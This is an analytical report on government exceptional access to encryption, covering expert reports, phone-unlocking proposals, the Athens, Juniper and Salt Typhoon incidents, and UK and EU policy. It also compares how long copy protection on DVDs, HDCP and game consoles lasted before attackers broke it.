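
The argument from complexity rests on experience. Even ordinary encryption software contains serious errors that experts overlook for years. The 2015 group cited Heartbleed, a missing check in a widely used program that went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft. It also cited a well-known 1978 protocol with a flaw that a researcher found only 17 years later. Even the NSA made a mistake in Clipper's fairly simple access mechanism, so the LEAF could be forged. Outsiders would also find access mechanisms harder to test, because officials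 would want to use them secretly.

The 1997 group tried to show how large a complete system would have to be. It counted more than 800 encryption products and over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, and expected 100 million internet users by 2000. Those users would create hundreds of billions of session keys. For each request, a recovery centre would have to:

1. confirm that the officer and the court order were genuine
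2. identify the right user and data, and check that the order covered the right dates
3. recover the key, send it securely and record what it had done.

Centres around the world would have two hours to do this. Abelson and colleagues thought that few if any secure systems worked on such a scale, even with a deadline of a day. They also described how a thief could steal an officer's digital signature key and use it to sign requests for other people's keys.

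These figures show that the system would be large and hard to run, but they do not measure how often it would fail. Heartbleed is evidence that complicated software has flaws, but people kept using encrypted websites after it. Deciding whether police access is worth having requires knowing how much additional harm it would cause, which none of the four reports could estimate.

The third argument is that stores of keys attract attackers. A thief would normally have to attack people one at a time, but one who stole a recovery agent's database could read the data of all its customers, a class break caused by the access system itself. One defence is to split each key among several organisations, as Clipper did. The National Academies described a version with five shares, any three of which can rebuild the key, so a thief with two learns nothing. The 1997 group argued that even a two-way split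 would at least double the agents' costs, and that fast access would still require a place to reassemble the key.

The design that is easiest to check may also be the most dangerous. If every device encrypts its keys for one recovery centre, the system is simple enough that someone might prove it secure, provided the centre does its job properly. But anyone who obtains the centre's single private key can recover every device's keys. Giving each user a separate recovery key limits the damage but creates many more keys to distribute and look after.

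### The case for unlocking phones

The best answer to these arguments was to ask for less access. Around 2018 several respected technologists proposed ways to open locked phones that the police already held, but not to read messages in transit. They included Ray Ozzie, who had served on the 1996 committee and later been Microsoft's chief software architect; Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego; and Ernest Brickell, who had helped to review Skipjack in 1993.

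In Ozzie's scheme, called Clear, each phone encrypts its own passcode with the manufacturer's public key. Officers with a warrant make the phone display the encrypted passcode and send it to the manufacturer, which decrypts it with a private key kept in a secure vault. When the officers unlock the phone, a chip permanently freezes it so nobody can alter the evidence or use the phone to impersonate its owner. Savage's design keeps the passcode in a part of the phone that officers can reach only by physically connecting to it. They also need the manufacturer's authorisation and must hold the phone for a set period before it opens.

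These restrictions address much of the earlier criticism. A phone's stored data has no forward secrecy to lose. An attacker who steals the manufacturer's key must still physically have each phone, so he cannot spy on millions of people remotely. Freezing the phone alerts its owner to the access, and a long waiting period stops an official from secretly opening a phone at a border crossing.

Supporters also pointed out that phone makers already protect a secret of comparable value, the key that proves a software update is genuine. Anyone who stole it could try to install malicious software on many phones. Supporters argued that if companies can guard that key, they can guard one for unlocking phones. Large companies also already check and answer warrants for customer data on their own servers.

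The National Academies described two differences between keys for signing updates and keys for unlocking phones. A stolen update key is useful only to somebody who can write working malicious software for the target, whereas a stolen unlocking key is immediately useful to anyone holding a phone. Companies also sign updates rarely and with a small, highly trusted staff, while the committee thought American police might make tens of thousands of unlocking requests a year. Even 20,000 would mean about 55 a day, so more employees would need access to the system, creating more opportunities for bribery or error. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by giving each phone its own key, but they would then have to protect a database of keys for billions of devices.

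Critics also found a problem in the procedure. Eran Tromer, a cryptographer, pointed out that an attacker could load a victim's encrypted passcode into a doctored phone and let the police seize the phone. The police would get the passcode decrypted under a genuine warrant and type it into the phone, which would transmit it to the attacker. This resembles the "squeezing" attack on Clipper, which reused another person's valid LEAF. A manufacturer could require phones to prove their identity before it decrypts anything, but that check would also have to resist tampering.

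The wider objections were that other governments would demand the same service and that foreign customers might avoid American phones. Small companies would also have to plan for access from the start, because they could grow quickly. Unlocking a phone would also not recover messages that an app had encrypted separately, and a careful criminal could use such an app.

The proposals show that "unworkable in practice" was too broad if it covered every kind of access. They were specific enough for other experts to examine, as the 2015 group had asked. But they did not refute the 1997 finding, because they left out secret access and access to communications, two of the requirements that had made the job so difficult. In 2018 they were still designs on paper, so nobody could say how well a manufacturer would run one over many years.

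### Why the 2018 committee gave no verdict

The committee that wrote the 2018 report considered three designs for access. Its fourteen members included cryptographers, lawyers, industry security experts and an official from the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation. The committee's instructions ruled out deciding whether the government should require access. They also did not include reviewing particular designs, so the committee used the three to test a list of eight questions for decision makers.

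The questions ask how far a proposal would:

1. give investigators the access they want, at the necessary scale and speed
2. affect the security of the devices or data concerned, and cybersecurity in general
3. affect privacy, civil liberties and human rights
4. affect commerce and innovation
5. cost money, and who would pay
6. fit existing law and other government priorities
7. affect other countries and depend on what they do
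8. allow effective oversight.

The report contains no verdict because of the committee's instructions, but the committee would have struggled to reach one anyway. It did not know how many criminals would switch to encryption that police could not access, or how many foreign customers would stop buying American products. It also found it difficult to measure the security risk that police access would add. Even with good figures, its members could have disagreed about how to weigh solved murders against stolen secrets, which is not a technical question.

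The committee did agree on one finding, that adding exceptional access to encryption schemes "necessarily weakens their security to some degree", while leaving it out hampers investigations to some degree. This confirms that access adds risk, but "some degree" could mean a negligible amount or a disastrous one. Both sides can therefore quote the finding, which is compatible with either requiring access or refusing it.

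### How independent were the reports?

The 1997 and 2015 reports are best counted as one opinion, updated by the same people, because all eleven people who wrote the first also signed the second. Daniel Weitzner, one of the four new signatories, had attended the meeting in 1997. Alan Davidson, who announced the 1997 report for CDT, also took part in the early discussions that led to the 2015 report.

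The two official committees were more independent, though not completely. Of the eleven, Peter Neumann sat on the 1996 committee and John Gilmore gave it documents and advice. Susan Landau, who joined the group in 2015, sat on the 2018 committee. Rivest reviewed a draft of that committee's report, and Bellovin belonged to the board that oversaw it. The Hewlett Foundation helped fund both the 2018 study and the MIT programme that brought the group together in 2015. Still, one member of the group could not have dictated a consensus to a committee of fourteen or sixteen people, and the National Academies did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

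The official committees, which included people from law enforcement or intelligence, reached milder conclusions than the specialists. The specialists may have understood the dangers better, or they may have given too little weight to the benefits for police, which they said in 1998 they had not tried to assess. The committees' conclusions may also have been milder because a committee that needs every member's agreement tends to choose wording they can all accept.

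Overlapping authorship matters little for the argument about forward secrecy, which any competent reader can check and which would be just as good with one signature as with fifteen. It matters more for the claim that a global system was beyond the competence of the field, because that is a professional judgement that outsiders have to take largely on trust. When the same people repeated it in 2015, they added little to the evidence. Ozzie and Brickell, who had been involved in these questions for just as long, thought that at least the problem of locked phones was worth trying to solve.

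## Have later events confirmed the warnings about built-in access?

No government has run an exceptional access scheme for modern end-to-end encryption at scale. With this kind of encryption, only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys, so the company carrying a message cannot read it. The experts' central warning, that police access to such messages would endanger everyone who uses this encryption, is therefore untested. The evidence for it comes from related systems. People most often cite the wiretapping of Greek politicians in 2004 and 2005, a sabotaged random number generator discovered in 2015, and the Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies disclosed in 2024.

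### The Athens wiretaps

For several months until March 2005, somebody tapped more than a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network. According to *The Athens Affair* (Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, IEEE Spectrum, 2007), the phones included those of the prime minister, his defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officers, activists and journalists.

Vodafone used Ericsson telephone exchanges, which came with part of a lawful interception system installed. This part could copy a call to a second line. To use it officially, an operator also had to buy a management system, in which staff would enter and log each authorised tap. Vodafone had not bought the additional hardware, software and passwords, which would have cost millions of dollars according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006).

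The intruders wrote software to switch on the dormant copying function and planted it in four exchanges. The software ran to 6,500 lines of code in a specialist Ericsson language, according to The Register (2007). It sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones and hid itself. Vodafone discovered the taps only because text messages began to fail and it asked Ericsson to find out why. Vodafone removed the software at once and erased important logs, which made it harder to trace the culprits. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million.

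The intruders used an access system against the people it was supposed to serve. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis notes that Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in interception features attract abuse, and that Bellovin agreed but put more weight on the lack of proper logs and procedures. A supporter of lawful interception could fairly reply that Vodafone had the part of the system that could tap calls but lacked the part that kept records. But people who could rewrite the exchange's software might have been able to falsify its records too.

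The case does not closely match the designs that the expert reports examined. The intruders stole no keys and broke no encryption, because calls are unencrypted when they pass through a telephone exchange. They had so much control over the exchanges that they might have managed to write a copying function themselves, but Ericsson's feature saved them that work.

### The altered constants in Juniper's equipment

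In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen devices, which organisations use to connect their offices through encrypted links. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, describes two weaknesses that the code created. One let an attacker log in remotely as an administrator, and the other let an attacker who had merely recorded encrypted traffic decrypt it later.

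The second weakness came from how the devices produced the random numbers they needed for encryption keys. They used a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and NIST had adopted as a standard. It relies on two fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of sQ's horizontal coordinate and uses sP to produce its next secret number. Calculating s from sQ is practically impossible.

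But whoever chose the points could have picked them so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. That person could then calculate:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

An attacker therefore needs only one output to find the generator's next secret number and predict everything the generator produces afterwards, including encryption keys. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

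Juniper had replaced the NSA's Q with one of its own. It also said that its devices passed the output through a second, safer generator, but Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error prevented the second generator from running. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another value. Changing only a few constants made the traffic readable, and Juniper did not notice the change for three years. Matthew Green, who took part in the analysis, wrote in *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) that the generator was potentially a back door even before the intruder changed it.

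This is closer to what the experts feared, because anyone who knew one secret number could decrypt the traffic of every device running the altered software. It also exposes another danger. If devices encrypt copies of their keys for an escrow agent, an attacker who can replace the agent's public key with his own gains the access meant for the police. Guarding the agent's private key well, or splitting it among five organisations, would not prevent this.

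The comparison has limits. Juniper never described Dual EC as an access system, and nobody has proved that the NSA kept the number d for its own points. An intruder who can alter a company's source code can also plant other kinds of back doors, as this one did with the administrator login, but Dual EC made it possible to plant one with a tiny change that looked harmless. Juniper declined to give details of the intrusion, so outsiders do not know whose traffic the intruder read.

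### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that officials with a court order can tap calls. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese government hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

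The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed much of this in a joint statement on 13 November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected companies.

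The theft of that last kind of information fits the warnings well. A list of wiretap targets could tell a foreign government which of its spies the FBI had identified, so an access system is useful to an intelligence service even if the service never listens to a call. Much of the other damage did not depend on the wiretap law, because telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes and carry ordinary calls and texts in a form they can read. The two agencies did not say whether the hackers had listened to anybody through the wiretap systems.

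In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to protect themselves against China by using only end-to-end encrypted communications. Another part of the US government had complained about this technology for a decade.

All three cases support the experts' more modest claim that access adds risk, but they give little indication of how much. Telephone companies in many countries have had interception systems for decades, and only a few serious abuses have become public. But the Greek taps went unnoticed for months and the Juniper change for years, so there have probably been other cases that aren't publicly known.

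### Did investigators "go dark"?

Police and intelligence officials also predicted that encryption would leave investigators unable to read evidence even with a court order, a problem the FBI called "going dark". This prediction has largely come true for the content of messages. The European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025) estimates that about 97% of mobile messages now travel through messaging apps rather than as ordinary texts, and that 60% to 80% of those apps use end-to-end encryption. A traditional wiretap on a suspect's phone line therefore misses most of what the suspect writes.

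Investigators do not necessarily know less than they used to. Encryption usually leaves metadata exposed, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The Commission cites a Spanish investigation into a young woman's disappearance, in which a telephone company's location records put a suspect in the same area and ruled out others. Police and court requests to service providers for data also tripled between 2017 and 2022. The increase could mean that the data is more useful or that more crimes leave digital traces, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that investigators are losing access to evidence.

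Cloud backups have been another way around encrypted phones. By default, Apple holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can decrypt them when it receives a lawful request. This is the best working example supporters of access have, because it covers an enormous number of users and no theft of the keys is publicly known. But it only involves a company looking after its own customers' data, and other companies have done worse. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email, and Microsoft could not establish how they had obtained it.

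Police also buy tools that exploit flaws in phones. In 2016 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone that had belonged to a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then dropped the case when an outside party supplied a way in. By 2020 the research group Upturn had found that at least 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought phone-extraction tools. FBI leaders said repeatedly that agents had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in a single year, but in 2018 the Bureau admitted that it had miscounted. The *Washington Post* put the real number between 1,000 and 2,000.

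European police are less positive about these tools. They told a group of officials and experts set up in 2023 that licences are expensive, that the tools soon become obsolete, and that even the most powerful equipment fails on some modern phones with security chips and complex passwords. The European Commission reports that some member states decrypt stored data in 15% to 20% of attempts, and others in more than 66%. Such a wide gap suggests that a lack of money and expertise is part of the problem, although the countries may also be dealing with different kinds of phones. Buying these tools also gives the police a reason to want security flaws in phones left unfixed, which the Commission admits can conflict with its cybersecurity policy.

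In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals, and read millions of messages as people sent them. The operation led to more than 6,500 arrests and the seizure of nearly €900 million. But the Commission calls it one of few such successes and says many criminal groups have since moved back to ordinary encrypted apps.

That move is evidence about how many criminals would avoid a service that the police could read, a question the National Academies could not answer in 2018. Two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in an essay the same year that criminals would not simply switch services. They suggested that a messaging company could secretly add an officer to a suspect's chat, so that the officer's device would receive the messages like any other participant's. Criminals' return to popular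 apps shows that access to those apps would reach some serious offenders, but also that criminals change services when they learn that the police are reading their messages. No major messaging company is known to have adopted the GCHQ proposal, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

Investigators say they still lack access mainly to the content of end-to-end encrypted messages while a crime is being planned, and to data on the best-protected phones. The Commission also lists obstacles that access to encryption keys would not fix, such as records that companies delete within days, conflicting laws in different countries and a shortage of staff to analyse seized data.

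### Britain's order to Apple

The British government has recently tried to preserve one of these alternatives. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Early in 2025 it issued one to Apple concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys to most iCloud data, including backups, only on the user's devices.

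Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain in February 2025. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, expressed "grave concern" about the order and asked for a legal review. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Britain had replaced the order with one covering only British users, and a tribunal then dismissed Apple's challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple also challenged the narrower order, according to Constantin's *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (August 2026).

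On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal rejected the argument that admitting this would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection as of 21 November, and that existing users will have to turn it off by a date Apple had not announced. The feature is still available in other countries.

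None of this tests whether exceptional access can be secure. As far as anybody outside knows, Apple did not build a new way into its strongest encryption. It withdrew that encryption from one country, and it still holds the keys for new users there. A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. That may be enough for investigators. The withdrawal harms British customers who wanted protection against a thief at Apple or a hacker in its data centres, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with crime. Because the notice is secret, engineers cannot examine what the government asked for, which was the 2015 group's main complaint about earlier proposals.

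### The European Union's search for a method

The EU has been more open about its aims, but it has not chosen a design. In June 2025 the European Commission promised a "technology roadmap" on encryption for the second quarter of 2026. The roadmap is meant to identify ways for police to read encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The Commission appointed an expert group and gave it twelve months. In April 2026 it still said the group's conclusions were due that year.

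Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), had reviewed the police-led report behind this plan and found it well argued, but strictly from a law enforcement perspective. It found no concrete solutions in the report, only the hope that somebody would find a "magic bullet". Independent specialists worried about being left out of the search, and in May 2025, 39 organisations and 43 experts asked to take part (EDRi, *Technical experts call on Virkkunen for a seat on the table*, 2025).

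The officials who recommended the roadmap had already advised against asking companies to build in anything likely to weaken encryption "in a generalised or systemic way" for all users. Taken strictly, that would rule out a master key in every phone or messaging app. It might still allow police to hack individual suspects' devices, as some forces already do. Sweden wants faster action. The Swedish Delegation's *Non-paper on Lawful Access to Data for Law Enforcement* (2026), written in April and circulated for a June meeting, warned that police across Europe were losing ground to criminals who use encryption.

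The EU is having a related debate about scanning messages for child sexual abuse material, which a temporary regime allows online services to do voluntarily. In July 2026 the European Parliament backed an exemption for end-to-end encrypted chats, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). Later that month the EU extended the regime until 2028.

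## How long has copy protection lasted when the attacker owns the device?

Copy protection depends on a key hidden inside a device that the customer owns, such as a DVD player. He can open the device, probe its circuits and replace its software for as long as he likes. In *Hardening With Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation, Weston (2018) quoted an old rule of computer security that your computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. A customer who attacks copy protection has that access from the day he buys the device.

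Designers can still try to make an attack slow, expensive or hard to repeat. One measure of their success is time to compromise, the time from a protection's release to its first public defeat. For seven well-known systems, it ranges from seven months to more than twelve years.

### Seven protections

| Protection | Release | First public defeat | Months | What failed | Class break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
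| CSS (DVD) | November 1996 | October 1999 | 35 | A badly hidden key in a software player, and a weak cipher | Yes, for every disc |
| AACS (Blu-ray) | June 2006 | January 2007 | 7 | Keys that software players left readable in a computer's memory | Only in part, because publishers could change keys for new discs |
| HDCP version 1 | February 2000 | September 2010 | 127 | Secrecy of the master key | Yes, for every device |
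| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | December 2006 | 13 | A programming error in the controlling software | Yes, on two software versions, until an update |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | 45 | An error in handling USB devices, and later the signing key | Yes |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 | An error in permanent start-up code | Yes, for every console sold by then |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 148 | Start-up code, when someone disturbed the chip's power supply | Yes, for the 2013 model, but each console needs hardware work |

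The dates for CSS and AACS are the commonly reported ones. AACS, the Advanced Access Content System, was the film industry's replacement for CSS. Attackers broke both through software players on ordinary computers, where the owner can inspect everything. CSS also had only 40-bit keys, so trying every key took 65,536 times less work than for DES.

Breaking copy protection does more damage to films than to console games. A decrypted film plays on any computer, so one broken player can be used to supply everybody with copies. To play a copied console game, each person normally needs a console whose protection has also been defeated.

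HDCP, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. A central authority holds the master key, S, a 40-by-40 table of secret numbers. Each device has a public list of 40 numbers, v, and a private list that the authority calculates as S × v. When devices A and B connect, each multiplies its own private list by the other's public one. The table is symmetric, so they get the same result and can use it as a shared key:

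(S × v_A) · v_B = (S × v_B) · v_A

These equations are linear, so anyone with enough of them can work out the table. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that anyone with the keys of 40 suitably different devices could calculate the master key in seconds. An attacker could then create new device keys that no list of banned keys would contain.

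Somebody posted the HDCP master key online in September 2010, and Intel, HDCP's developer, confirmed that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* concluded that HDCP no longer provided any security, but expected consumers to notice little difference. Unlike the CSS break, the leak did not immediately produce a program that anybody could download. A report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) said that using the key would require custom hardware. The leak also did not affect HDCP version 2, which Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) treats as a separate protocol.

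In August 2010 an Australian company announced a USB device that let PlayStation 3 owners run copied games, and Sony blocked it with an update. In December a group of hackers called fail0verflow announced a way to break the console's protection that Sony could not block. The console accepts only programs that carry Sony's digital signature, and Sony's signature method needs a new random number for each signature. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, Sony had used the same number repeatedly. Two signatures made with the same number give two equations with the same two unknowns, which can be solved to find the private signing key. Anyone with that key can sign their own programs. Sony could not simply reject the old signatures, because its customers' existing games would have stopped working.

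On the Switch, the flaw was in the boot ROM, the first code that runs when a device starts. The factory builds this code into the chip, so no update can change it. Temkin (2018), a security researcher who found the flaw, believed it affected a whole family of Nvidia chips. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) reported that Nintendo had already shipped 14.8 million consoles, none of which it could repair. Nintendo could only fix the chips in new consoles.

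### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, after two earlier consoles that hackers had broken much sooner. The company wanted to prevent piracy and cheating in online games. Console makers often sell the machine below cost and earn their money from games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Tony Chen, an engineer who worked on the console's security, explained the design publicly in 2019. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises one of his talks.

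The designers assumed that the console's owner was the attacker. They trusted only the main processor chip, whose features were too small to alter economically. The owner could replace any other part with equipment that imitated it, so the designers treated everything the processor read from the disc drive, hard drive or memory as possibly false. They also assumed that the owner would attack every pin on the chip.

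According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that a pirate would save money only after copying more than ten. It did not try to stop everybody, since someone with the tools that semiconductor companies use to analyse chips could get past almost any protection.

A separate security processor, on the same chip, controls how the console starts:

1. The boot ROM checks and decrypts the next program.
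2. Each program checks the one after it, and the security processor records a hash, a short fingerprint, of each stage.
3. The chip makes each key available only at the stage that needs it, then locks it away until the next restart.
4. When a game runs, the processor decrypts it and encrypts it again under a different key before placing it in memory outside the chip.

The Xbox One's chip contains fuses that an update can blow but nobody can restore. They prevent an owner from going back to older software with known flaws. The console keeps its operating system in a part of storage that programs cannot change, so a restart removes any tampering. Microsoft also changed the keys with each version of the system software. An attacker who broke one version could not use its keys to decrypt the next, according to Markus Gaasedelen's summary of his own research in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One*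 (2026).

Chen (2019) said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but that this trend had "come to an end". The Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both been on sale for nearly six years without anyone enabling piracy or cheating on them.

Chen's claim was stronger for the Xbox One than for the PlayStation 4. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* (2015) showed Linux, a free operating system, running on a PlayStation 4. A year later, in the talk *Console Hacking 2016*, group member marcan42 (2016) said the console had a security processor "that you can just ignore". Running Linux is not piracy, so this did not strictly contradict Chen. But on earlier consoles, piracy had usually followed once people could run their own programs.

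Gaasedelen, a security researcher, broke the Xbox One by attacking its boot ROM, the one important piece of code that Microsoft could not replace. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says the ROM holds about 19 kilobytes of executable code. The designers had kept the code small, reviewed it heavily and added random delays that made attacks hard to time. They had also switched off the connections engineers use to see what a chip is doing.

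He used fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake. He briefly disturbed the power supply twice during one start-up. Each disturbance worked about once in a hundred attempts, so both worked together about once in 10,000. He also had to build his own measuring equipment and run millions of tests to find the right settings. When the attack succeeded, he controlled the chip before it had checked any signatures. He could then decrypt the console's software and run his own programs at every level.

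He presented the work at the RE//verse conference in March 2026 and called it "a god mode hardware hack that cannot be patched". Pure Xbox (2026) noted that the hack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and X, and requires several hardware modifications. In 2018, Weston had listed protection against such glitches as a feature of the Xbox One X. TechSpot (2026) reported speculation that somebody might build the method into a chip that owners could install, but did not report that anyone had done so. It also described the practical threat to Microsoft as limited, because newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One.

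Gaasedelen's success disproves the popular claim that the console was "unhackable", but does not show that Microsoft missed its own target. The designers had expected that somebody with enough equipment could break in. The first successful attack took far more work than copying ten games would justify, and it came after most of the console's commercial life. The designers' claim about preventing low-cost piracy held within its stated limits, at least as of March 2026. It would no longer hold for the 2013 model if a cheap, easily installed chip became available.

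### What counts as a defeat?

People disagree about when hackers defeated the Xbox 360. In 2006 they changed the software in its disc drive so that it accepted copied games, which a games publisher would have counted as a defeat. Michael Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) lists how long 13 devices lasted. It leaves out the disc drive attack and uses the date when hackers could run their own programs. In *Console Hacking 2010*, the fail0verflow talk that announced the PlayStation 3 break, Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) agreed that the drives were "completely hacked" but said that they didn't care about piracy.

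Even a single defeat can be dated in more than one way. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007), the notice that described the console's programming error, dates the first working attack, done in private, to 16 November 2006, 12 months after the console's release. The hackers demonstrated the attack in public on 30 December, after 13 months, and published the details on 28 February 2007, after 15 months. An update had introduced the error on 31 October 2006, so the attackers needed only 16 days to exploit it.

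Many successful attacks probably remain private. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the HDCP master key in about two weeks. He refused to publish his method because he feared prosecution under an American law against defeating copy protection. In a statement that The Outerhaven reproduced, fail0verflow said several people had independently found the Switch's boot ROM flaw before anyone published it. *Nintendo Switch Hack Released Alongside Linux Port*, by Palumbo, reports that Temkin had planned to wait until 15 June 2018, but a leak on 23 April brought the release forward. Time to compromise therefore measures how long it took the public to learn of a break, and somebody may have used it long before.

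How long protection lasts also depends on hackers' motives. Sony at first let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux. Steil argued that most console hackers want to run their own software, so few had a reason to attack a console that already allowed it. Sony removed the option from a new model in September 2009, and a working break appeared about 12 months later. Measured from that change, the PlayStation 3's protection lasted about as long as the Xbox 360's.

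The timing supports Steil's explanation, but an editorial in GamesIndustry.biz replied that plenty of people had attacked the console before Sony removed Linux, and that selling devices that enable piracy is a big business. Steil's list overstates the importance of hobbyists because it omits the attack on the Xbox 360's drives, which was meant to play copied games. He also claims that nobody would ever have broken the PlayStation 3 if Sony had kept Linux, but this is impossible to test.

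The same doubt applies to the Xbox One. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that many of its games also ran on ordinary computers and Microsoft let owners install their own programs in a developer mode, so pirates and hobbyists both had easier options than breaking the console. Its twelve years without a public break are therefore evidence of good engineering combined with weak demand for a break, and nobody knows how long the same design would have lasted against the people who attacked the Switch.

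Some breaks also work in a laboratory but are impractical for ordinary owners. The first public attack on the PlayStation 3, in January 2010, gave the hacker George Hotz control of its most privileged software, but it was unreliable and needed awkward hardware. Bushing and colleagues called it "academic". Even an easy method may attract few users. Bushing and colleagues counted one million users of the program that let owners of Nintendo's Wii run unofficial software, or 1.4% of the about 73 million consoles sold.

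A different problem is that unbroken systems have no end date. Someone compiling the table in October 2019 might have left out the Xbox One for this reason, although its protection had already lasted 71 months. Leaving out unbroken systems makes copy protection look weaker than it is, because the strongest systems are missing.

These choices change the typical figure considerably:

| What is counted | Median time to compromise |
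|---|---|
| First public defeat, all seven systems | 35 months |
| Earliest published weakness or partial break, all seven | 21 months |
| The table as of October 2019, without the unbroken Xbox One | 24 months |
| First public defeat, the four consoles only | 29 months |
| The four consoles, with the PlayStation 3 counted from the removal of Linux | 13 months |
| Steil's list, for the 12 devices with a figure | About 3 months |

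The average for the seven systems is 55 months, well above the median, because HDCP and the Xbox One lasted so long. Steil's figure is much lower, partly because his list includes devices with simpler protection, such as phones, music players and the first iPad, which lasted one day. These figures can't be used to predict how long the next device will last, because both lists consist of products that became famous or that hackers found interesting. They show that a claim such as "copy protection lasts about a year" means little without a definition of what counts as a defeat and for whom.

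In 2001, Schneier estimated that copy protection would last weeks in an ordinary software player and perhaps a few years in secure hardware. He was right that hardware would last longer, but Blu-ray's software players lasted months, and the Xbox One lasted several times longer than he expected any hardware to last against professional attackers.

### What made protection last longer?

Microsoft's three consoles are the best evidence that design made a difference, because the same company faced similar opponents each time. The original Xbox, released in 2001, lasted 4 months, the Xbox 360 lasted 13 months and the Xbox One lasted 148 months. The original Xbox stored its secret start-up code in a separate chip and sent it unencrypted across the circuit board to the processor, so a hacker could read it with simple equipment. In the Xbox 360, Microsoft put that code inside the processor, encrypted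 part of the memory and gave each console its own keys. The Xbox One added the security processor and the keys that changed with each software version.

Giving each device unique keys limits the damage when somebody extracts one, because that key does not unlock the other devices. This helps only if the attacker cannot calculate the remaining keys, and HDCP failed because attackers could. Unique keys also do not protect a secret that every device relies on. Each PlayStation 3 had unique keys, but every console accepted software signed with the same Sony key, so the loss of that signing key defeated the protection on all of them.

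Revocation means refusing to accept a stolen key. In 2007 the organisation that runs AACS stopped a compromised player from decrypting new discs, but hackers soon extracted keys from other players. The stolen keys still decrypted discs already on sale, since nobody can change the data pressed into them. Revocation works better on a console that needs regular updates, because the manufacturer can replace keys and software together and use fuses to stop the owner from undoing the change.

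Updates can repair a class break if the flaw is in replaceable software. Microsoft fixed the Xbox 360's programming error, which an earlier update had introduced, six days after receiving the full details. Nintendo had less success with the Wii. Bushing and colleagues counted nine updates in three years, eight of them mainly to close security holes. They estimated that Nintendo had made about 30 million consoles with a flaw in their start-up software before correcting it, and owners of those consoles could keep exploiting the flaw.

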